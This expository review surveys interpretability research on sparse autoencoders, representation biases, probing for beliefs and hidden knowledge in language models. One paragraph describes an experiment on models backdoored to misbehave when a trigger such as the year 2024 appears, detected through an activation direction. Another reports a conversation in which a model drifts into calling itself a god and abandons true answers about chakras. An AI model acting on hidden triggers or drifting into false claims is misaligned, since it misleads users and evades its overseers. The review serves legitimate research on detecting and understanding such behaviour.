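Researchers cannot normally check whether a sparse autoencoder has found the right features, because nobody knows which features a language model has. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four kinds of autoencoder and measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that a reconstruction captures. When all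 the features were equally common, three of the four explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. One of these three matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth kind, which keeps a fixed number of features active, found 99.9 per cent of the true directions.

Korznikov and colleagues then made some features much more common than others, as they are in real models. All four kinds now explained 71 per cent of the variance. The fourth found 43 per cent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The training objective helps explain this, because leaving out a feature of strength 1 adds about 0.01 to the average squared error if the feature appears in one input in 100, but only 0.0001 if it appears in one in 10,000.

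A comparison on real language models tested ordinary autoencoders against versions with some parts fixed at random values or with directions kept close to random starting points. The restricted versions scored 0.87 against 0.90 for the ordinary ones on an automatic test of how interpretable the features were, 0.69 against 0.72 on picking out known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted edits to the model. The directions kept close to their starting points were not wholly random, since they had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with the original direction, which still allows a cosine of up to 0.6 with a direction at right angles to it. The comparison casts more doubt on the tests than on the autoencoders, because a good score does not show that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

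*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends separate measurements of reconstruction, recovery of known features and preservation of the model's behaviour. A feature can look neat without affecting behaviour, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) points out. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that, among ten features that each responded to a person's name, removing the more selective ones tended to have less effect (r = −0.56). With only ten features, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 9 per cent of the time, so it is weak evidence of a general pattern.

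### Equal performance, unequal variance

An autoencoder's bias toward features that explain a lot of variance would do little harm if those features mattered most to the network. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested whether they do, using networks whose tasks were completely controlled. In the simplest experiment, a network received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and had to report two features. The easy one was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to report both perfectly, even on inputs it had not seen.

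In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly the network represented a feature by running a probe in reverse. They used the feature's value to predict every unit's activation and calculated how much of the variance these predictions explained. In the last hidden layer, the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard feature about 5 per cent. The difference is smaller when measured as a distance. Both features are present half of the time, so the variance each explains grows with the square of the distance between the average activation patterns with and without it. A tenfold difference in variance therefore means that the hard feature moved the pattern about a third as far as the easy one.

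The network used the hard feature's direction to produce its answers. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse every answer about the hard feature by pushing the activations along this direction, and doing so changed no answers about the easy feature unless the push was extremely large. The easy feature's direction worked the same way but needed a larger push.

Common methods of analysis would have missed the hard feature. Principal component analysis, for example, simplifies a set of patterns by finding the directions along which they vary most. The top two directions separated the patterns only by the easy feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two, the network was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature but performed at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four directions to do better than chance on the hard feature.

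Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, and the variance that feature explained kept growing while the network learned the hard one. Training the network on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but did not eliminate it.

Another reason the hard feature explains less variance is that a network can encode it in several ways. In a simpler case, a network can determine whether exactly one of two inputs is on by checking that at least one is on and that they are not both on. It can also check for the first without the second and the second without the first. These methods produce different patterns in the hidden units, and some of the resulting variance is not tied to the final answer. Lampinen and colleagues allowed for this by counting the variance explained by every combination of the four relevant inputs. This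 alone left a large gap between the easy and hard features, but when they also trained the hard feature first, the gap vanished and sometimes slightly reversed.

Features present in 10 per cent of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50 per cent. Part of the gap follows from how variance is calculated. For a feature present in a share *p* of inputs, the variance is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for the rare feature and 0.25 for the common one. Even if both shifted the activation pattern equally far, the rare feature would explain only 36 per cent as much variance.

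Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, where features that came earlier in the network's output also tended to explain more variance. But the bias does not always favour the easier feature. One type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn, and some training methods produced a slight bias toward the hard feature in the simple network.

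### Similar patterns and different computations

These biases also affect comparisons between networks. Representational similarity analysis measures how similar one network's activation patterns are for each pair of inputs, repeats this for a second network with the same inputs, and correlates the two sets of similarities. Researchers often use it to compare artificial networks with brains. When Lampinen and colleagues applied it to a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature, the network looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained only on hard features could even look more like networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs than like others trained on exactly the same task. Two systems may therefore score high only because they share their easiest features, or score low even though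 they compute the same things.

Homomorphic encryption is an extreme case of computation that an inspector cannot read from its representations. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A toy version of the RSA cipher can do this for multiplication. It encrypts a number by cubing it and taking the remainder after division by 33, which turns 2 into 8 and 4 into 31. Multiplying 8 by 31 and taking the remainder again gives 17, the encrypted form of 2 × 4 = 8. Fully homomorphic schemes extend this to any calculation, so a system can use information systematically at every step while a linear probe fails to find it.

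The encryption example shows that a failed probe does not prove that a network lacks the information. Lampinen and colleagues do not suggest that trained networks encrypt their features. Computing on encrypted features is usually too slow to be practical, and a similar need for efficiency may lead brains and networks to use simpler formats.

### What strength can still show

In the network with the easy and the hard feature, variance in the activations is a poor guide to a feature's importance, because each feature fully determines one of the two outputs. Larger output weights can compensate for a smaller change in the activations. They can do the same for the faint trace of the first letter in Servan-Schreiber and colleagues' network.

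Ignoring variance does not solve the problem, because many weak signals really are irrelevant. Only two directions in that network's last hidden layer can affect its two outputs. Interventions can distinguish relevant signals from irrelevant ones, but an experimenter can test only directions that some other method has already proposed. A large change along one direction may also mask others that normally contribute. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend starting from a full description of the system's behaviour and checking which parts of it the known features explain. If removing the easy feature leaves the network's answers about the hard one unchanged, something else must account for those answers.

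Strength is most informative when the direction, layer and network stay the same and overlapping features do not change. A higher reading then means more of the feature. For example, the trace of the hidden ball in Munakata and colleagues' network weakened with each step the ball stayed covered. Strength also predicts how easily a disturbance will change an answer, which is why the hard feature needed a smaller push. It can affect later learning too. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on their network's activations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. Whenever the two features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one.

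A large difference in activations can also be useful for detection, even if the network does not use the direction the inspector has chosen. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appeared, such as a sign that the year was 2024. The experimenters asked a model whether it was doing something dangerous and took the difference between its activations for yes and no answers. Readings along this direction were higher for triggered inputs than for normal ones more than 99 per cent of the time. MacDiarmid and colleagues thought this worked because activations for the two kinds of input were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. A high reading does not show that the model represented its behaviour as dangerous.

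All these uses assume that a direction keeps its meaning. Lampinen, Li and colleagues found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) that readings along a direction fitted in one context can reverse within a few turns, and that pushing a model along the same direction can have very different effects at different points in the conversation.

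## From internal states to claims about what a model knows

Even if a direction kept the same meaning in every conversation, its activity alone would not show what a model believes. If the directions for *Paris* and *capital city* are both active in a language model, the model may be processing the claim that Paris is a capital, the claim that it is not, or a request for a hotel in Paris. To show that the model believes that Paris is the capital of France, an inspector has to show that it combines concepts into this proposition and treats the proposition as true when generating text. For the belief to count as knowledge, the proposition must at least also be true.

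### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers need to interpret AI systems in terms of propositions and the systems' attitudes to them, which he calls propositional interpretability. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active, the system may be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. The attitude matters too, because a system that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal. Other attitudes include intention, supposition and credence.

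Some attitudes are active and others dormant. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, but judges that France has won more medals than Australia only at a particular moment. Chalmers places a neural network's dormant attitudes in its weights and its active ones in its activations. The dormant ones resemble the dispositions that Block and Jackson proposed, so an inspector still has to look for them by choosing inputs and reading what those inputs produce.

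Chalmers's long-term goal is "thought logging", which means keeping a running list of a system's attitudes. The log of a chess program might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes *p or q* for every *q*. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only active attitudes, or searching for those that matter. A fuller log would also record which attitudes led to which others. In the Inspector Clouseau example, it would record whether he reasoned from his belief about the hotel or his belief about the train.

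Existing methods supply parts of such a log. Chalmers describes probes that read the state of the board from a network trained to play Othello. When the experimenters changed the pattern for a black piece on one square to the pattern for a white piece, the network's moves changed to match. But each probe covers only one proposition, chosen in advance. Feng and colleagues made probing more flexible by detecting names and countries separately, then using another probe to find which belonged together, as in *Greg lives in Italy*. Sparse autoencoders don't require a list of propositions, but they mostly find features that are closer to concepts, and sometimes the features don't represent concepts either. For example, a feature that is active when a model flatters someone may reflect a tendency to flatter rather than a representation of flattery. A model's written reasoning already consists of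 sentences, but it is often inaccurate about what led to the answer.

### Objections to speaking of beliefs

Some philosophers object that AI systems have no minds and so can have no beliefs. Chalmers replies that researchers can use a broader notion of attitude that does not require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. This reply avoids the dispute, but it is not very informative to learn that a language model has beliefs in a sense that also covers thermostats. Researchers still need to find out which more demanding conditions the model meets.

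Another objection is that the algorithm already explains everything the system does. Chalmers accepts that an algorithmic explanation may predict behaviour better. But it may be too complicated for people to follow, and it can leave out the reasons for an action and what different cases have in common. A system also doesn't need a language of thought to have attitudes. Chalmers thinks attitudes would remain useful for explaining people even if human brains turned out to be connectionist systems with no separate store of beliefs.

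Many philosophers hold that the content of a belief depends partly on the believer's surroundings. For example, a belief about water is about whatever liquid fills the local lakes. If so, a network's weights and activations are not enough to determine what it believes. Chalmers suggests either taking facts about the environment into account as well or settling for a description such as "the clear liquid around here".

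Language models are also unreliable. Chalmers points out that people make mistakes too, and that a model that always gives the same wrong answer may simply have a false belief. A model whose answer changes with the wording of the question may be in the state that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", where it isn't quite right to say either that the model believes something or that it doesn't.

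### Four conditions for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** The readings should usually be right about matters on which we expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** They should respect logic and probability and survive rewording. If the reading for *Paris is in France* is high, the reading for *Paris is not in France* should be low.
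- **Uniformity:** The same method of reading should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** The model should use the state as a belief when it works out what to write. If researchers reverse its reading for *umbrellas keep people dry*, its advice for a rainy day should get worse.

The probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained in 2023 to separate true statements from false ones did well on accuracy but failed the coherence condition. They were right more than 80 per cent of the time on a set of statements about common facts, but none of the statements contained a negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as *Paris is not the capital of France*, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after some training on other negated sentences. This failure could not have shown up on the original statements, because a probe that ignored the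 word "not" would have scored just as well on them.

There is also some evidence against uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false sometimes differs between affirmative and negative statements about cities. Azaria and Mitchell identified their probes by accuracy alone, which does not test whether the model uses the information the probes detect.

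The probes' readings therefore do not yet qualify as beliefs, but the model may still have beliefs. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes on negated statements and found that they separated true from false about as well as probes trained on the original statements. The activations therefore carried information that the old probes had missed. However, Herrmann and Levinstein ask for a uniform representation, and needing a new probe for each kind of sentence means that one has not been found. They allow that better methods may find one.

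Measuring a probe's accuracy also requires test statements whose truth is settled. Among such statements, the true ones are usually also easy to verify online or widely believed, so the probe may have learned to detect one of these properties instead of truth. The difference matters most for disputed questions, where nobody can check the probe's readings.

### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

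Researchers usually test a model's knowledge of a fact by marking one answer to one question. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a graded measure. They take the plausible answers to a question and use the model to give each one a score. Its knowledge of the fact, K, is the share of pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer in which the correct one scores higher:

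K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs

For example, two wordings of the correct answer and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. A method that ranks five of them correctly gives a K of 0.625. If K is 1, Gekhman and colleagues say the model knows the fact perfectly according to that method.

External scores use only the probabilities of the model's output. Two of them measure how likely the model is to produce the answer, with and without an adjustment for its length. For another, the researchers ask the model whether a proposed answer is correct and take the probability of an affirmative response. The internal score comes from a linear probe applied to the model's activations for the question and answer. The researchers define a model as having hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than any external score.

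The researchers tested three models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on about 1,700 questions. The questions asked whom someone had married, who wrote a book, which company made a product, or which label represented a musician, because such facts are hard to guess and have one clear answer. Each model produced 1,000 answers to each question, and another language model marked them. If these did not include the correct answer from the researchers' database, the researchers added it.

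The internal score gave a higher K than every external one for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40 per cent, which would raise a K of 0.5 to 0.7. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. The best external score always came from asking the model to check an answer, so the models were better at recognising correct answers than at producing them.

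For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. For 9 per cent of all questions, the model never produced the correct answer, but the probe ranked it above every incorrect one when the researchers added it to the set. An answer with a probability of 0.3 per cent would have a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 attempts, so these answers were probably rarer than that. The share fell to 7.2 per cent when Gekhman and colleagues also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1 per cent.

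The hidden knowledge has limited practical value if the right answer is never among those the model generates. When the researchers used the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers, average accuracy rose only from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. It would have been 32.0 per cent if the correct answer had always been among them.

### How much the classifier contributes

The internal score has one advantage in this comparison, because its probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions and the external scores had no training. The training questions were about different facts, so the probe cannot have memorised the test answers. The information that distinguishes the right author from the wrong ones must therefore come from the model's activations or the wording of the answers. But the probe may have learned a way of reading the activations that the model lacks, in which case the information would be, in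 Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's terms, in the model but not for it.

The probe may also have learned something simpler than correctness. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against the possibility that it had only learned to recognise likely answers. The correct answers in their training set were the models' own preferred answers, so such a probe would have given low ranks to correct answers that the models never produced. But the probe could still have learned what a well-formed answer looks like. The incorrect training answers were sampled with extra randomness, which can produce odd names, whereas the correct answers added to the test came from a database. A classifier trained only on the text of the answers would test this explanation.

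In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) ran a control of this kind on a different task, in which models wrote conclusions from premises. Ten simple features of the written answer, such as its length and format, predicted its correctness at least as well as probes did.

In their main experiment, Villuri and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the conclusions did. The model said yes every time and so scored exactly 50 per cent, but a probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96 (guessing would score 0.5). They then looked at the scores the model computes for YES and NO just before it answers. YES always scored higher, but the margin was usually larger for valid conclusions, and ranking the conclusions by this margin scored 0.89. Raising the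 cut-off for saying yes increased the model's accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. Most of the information that seemed hidden was therefore already in the output scores, but the model's default cut-off was badly placed.

A misplaced threshold cannot explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. The relevant comparison is between the two rankings, 0.89 for the margin and 0.96 for the probe. That difference shrank to less than 0.01 in a model with 8 billion parameters. These results make a large hidden store of knowledge look less likely, but they come from logic problems, not factual recall. The definition in *Inside-Out* also requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, and Gekhman and colleagues tested only three. A combination of the three, trained on the same 2,000 questions, might close part of the gap.

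Another way to find out what a probe contributes is to train it on another model's activations. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Masked by Consensus*, using probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Probes generally did about as well with another model's activations as with the model's own, partly because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On questions where two models differed, the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5 per cent for factual questions and none for mathematics. The probes were given only the question, so they could succeed by detecting easy questions. Gekhman and colleagues avoided this by comparing answers to the same question, but did not try another model's activations.

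A probe may also track recall more than truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on something it learned in training. A false answer based on a strong learned association therefore produces activations much like those of a true answer.

Later studies have found similar gaps, but not in every model. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), Park, Pyun and Jo report that probes consistently chose the right option more often than the two models they tested. *LUMOS* (2026) compares how probes and the models' own answers rank among a set of measures. For facts in the training data, probes ranked 18 places above the models' own answers at 7 billion parameters and 13 places above them at 13 billion, but below them at 32 billion. For facts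 outside the training data, probes had no such lead in the two smaller models, which supports the view that these models had stored facts they failed to express. Gekhman and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so their 40 per cent may not apply to the much larger models that most people now use.

### Truth signals in new contexts

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge of a fact as an average over every wording of the question, but they used only one wording to save computing time. Haller and colleagues tested the effect of wording directly. They took true and false statements and added typing errors, changed the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, or translated them into French and Spanish. They then trained and tested new probes on the altered statements, so poor results could not come from applying a probe trained on the original statements to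 unfamiliar ones.

For Llama 3.1 8B, probes scored at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original form. Scores fell as the statements became less like the training data, which Haller and colleagues estimated from the probability the model assigned to each statement. Translation lowered the scores even though it did not make the statements less probable. Scores fell about as fast for questions the model could answer correctly as for the full set. They fell less for sociology and marketing than for world history, and were not necessarily more robust for topics that seemed better covered in training.

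This is good evidence that the signal depends on wording, but less clear evidence that the knowledge itself is fragile. A typing error may prevent the model from identifying the statement without removing what it knows. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of their changes are artificial.

Evidence is mixed on whether probes work on new topics. Haller and colleagues cite several studies in which a probe trained on one set of statements failed on others, especially in different subject areas. They also cite some in which a probe partly succeeded because the tasks required similar skills. The failures count against the idea that a model represents truth along the same direction in every subject, though a new probe might still find the information.

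Lampinen and colleagues studied longer conversations with the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They fitted a direction to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. When they told the model it was "opposite day" and to give the opposite of every real answer, the readings reversed, so the direction might have tracked the answer the model was supposed to give. They then fitted a new direction to both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it would pick out factual answers in either case.

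They then replayed a conversation in which the model comes to describe the spiritual power of chakras and calls itself a god. The new direction still separated true from false answers to general questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, but its readings reversed for questions about chakras. The model's own answers changed too. Its accuracy fell from 99 to 95 per cent on general questions and from 78 per cent to zero on questions about chakras.

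The direction still worked for general facts, so it had not simply lost its meaning. The model's beliefs about chakras may have changed, or it may have been playing a role. Lampinen and colleagues favour role play. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker, and science fiction stories changed the readings much less than conversations did. The readings come from only a few conversations. The researchers also took them after the model had been given an answer, so they do not show that the direction caused any answers.

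A belief should sometimes change during a conversation. Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to require that beliefs stay stable over time, partly because a model can learn from its prompt. But the chakras conversation contained no good evidence for chakras, so learning does not justify this reversal.

This kind of stability differs from Cleeremans's, which is how long a system can keep one pattern active. Haller and colleagues compared the patterns that different wordings produce, and Lampinen and colleagues compared new patterns at different points in a conversation. No pattern faded in either case. A network could hold a pattern for a long time and still produce the opposite reading when someone rewords the question. It could also lose each pattern immediately but re-create the same one whenever the question came up. The dormant kind of belief that Chalmers describes depends more on reliable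 re-creation than on a pattern staying active.

### One fact in four tests

The Volvo B58 is a bus chassis made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58 and counted both "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" as correct.

| Answer | Probability of producing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
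| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **0.375** | **0.625** | **1** |

When the model answers freely, its answer is "BMW" about three quarters of the time, so someone who asked once would probably conclude that it does not know. Asking 1,000 times would produce "Volvo" about a dozen times but, as Gekhman and colleagues found, never "Volvo Buses".

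The second column of figures shows how the model would answer a multiple-choice question if it chose the option it was most likely to judge correct, although they did not set such a question. If the options were Volvo Buses, BMW and Stellantis, it would choose correctly. If BMW Group replaced BMW, the two best options would tie. If the options were only Volvo and BMW, it would choose BMW. The inspector could therefore get any of these results by changing the wrong options or the wording of the right one.

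The probe ranks both correct answers above all the others, so by this test the model knows the fact perfectly. But "Volvo" scores only 0.015 higher than "BMW Group", and even "Volvo Buses" scores below 0.5. Using the same probe to classify each answer as correct or incorrect, with a cut-off of 0.5, would reject all six.

Nobody has tested whether the model uses this fact in reasoning. Researchers could ask the model whether the owner of a Volvo B58 who needs a spare part should visit a bus workshop or a BMW dealer. If it recommended the workshop, they could reverse the internal reading and see whether the advice changed. The result might depend on the question, as it did in an experiment Chalmers describes. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but did not name the Eiffel Tower when asked to complete a sentence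 about a tower in Rome. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) counts a fact as known only if the model can recall it in different wordings and in both directions, a standard the edited fact would fail.

Gemma can rank the right answers first, but most people who ask it who makes the bus will get the answer "BMW". Reporting only that it "knows" or "does not know" the maker would leave out one of these findings. The tests may need different strengths of one representation or draw on separate ones, as with babies who look for a hidden toy but do not reach for it. With all four results, a user at least knows what to expect from each kind of question.

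### When a decision needs a yes or no

Some decisions still have only two outcomes. A hospital must decide whether to let a model answer questions about drug doses without review, and a developer that has tried to remove dangerous knowledge from a model must decide whether to release it. Refusing to give a verdict in such cases leaves someone else to choose the cut-off, perhaps without seeing the evidence.

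The right test depends on the decision. The hospital needs to know what the model will output, so it should rely on the model's free-form answers to questions worded in many ways. The developer should also consider internal rankings, because a new prompt or further training might bring out knowledge that does not normally appear in the model's answers. Gekhman and colleagues mention this risk.

The right cut-off for saying that a model "knows" something depends on how bad each mistake would be, so the hospital and the developer can reasonably reach different verdicts about the same model. Suppose that, for both decisions, the tests give a 60 per cent chance that the model has the relevant knowledge in a form that matters. If wrongly trusting the model would be nine times as bad for the hospital as wrongly doubting it, the hospital should say "knows" only when the chance is above 90 per cent,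 so here it should answer no. If wrongly assuming that the knowledge is gone would be nine times as bad for the developer as wrongly assuming that it remains, the developer should say "knows" whenever the chance is above 10 per cent, so here it should answer yes.

A cut-off also has to suit the conditions of its use. The one that raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy to 81 per cent worked for new logical structures but only partly for new wordings of the question, where accuracy was between 63 and 83 per cent. *Beyond Questions* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on a practical definition of knowledge in language models, and that what a model appears to know may depend on the task. A claim about what a model knows is therefore more useful if it comes with the test, the wording, the cut-off and the original scores, so that someone facing a different decision can choose a different cut-off.
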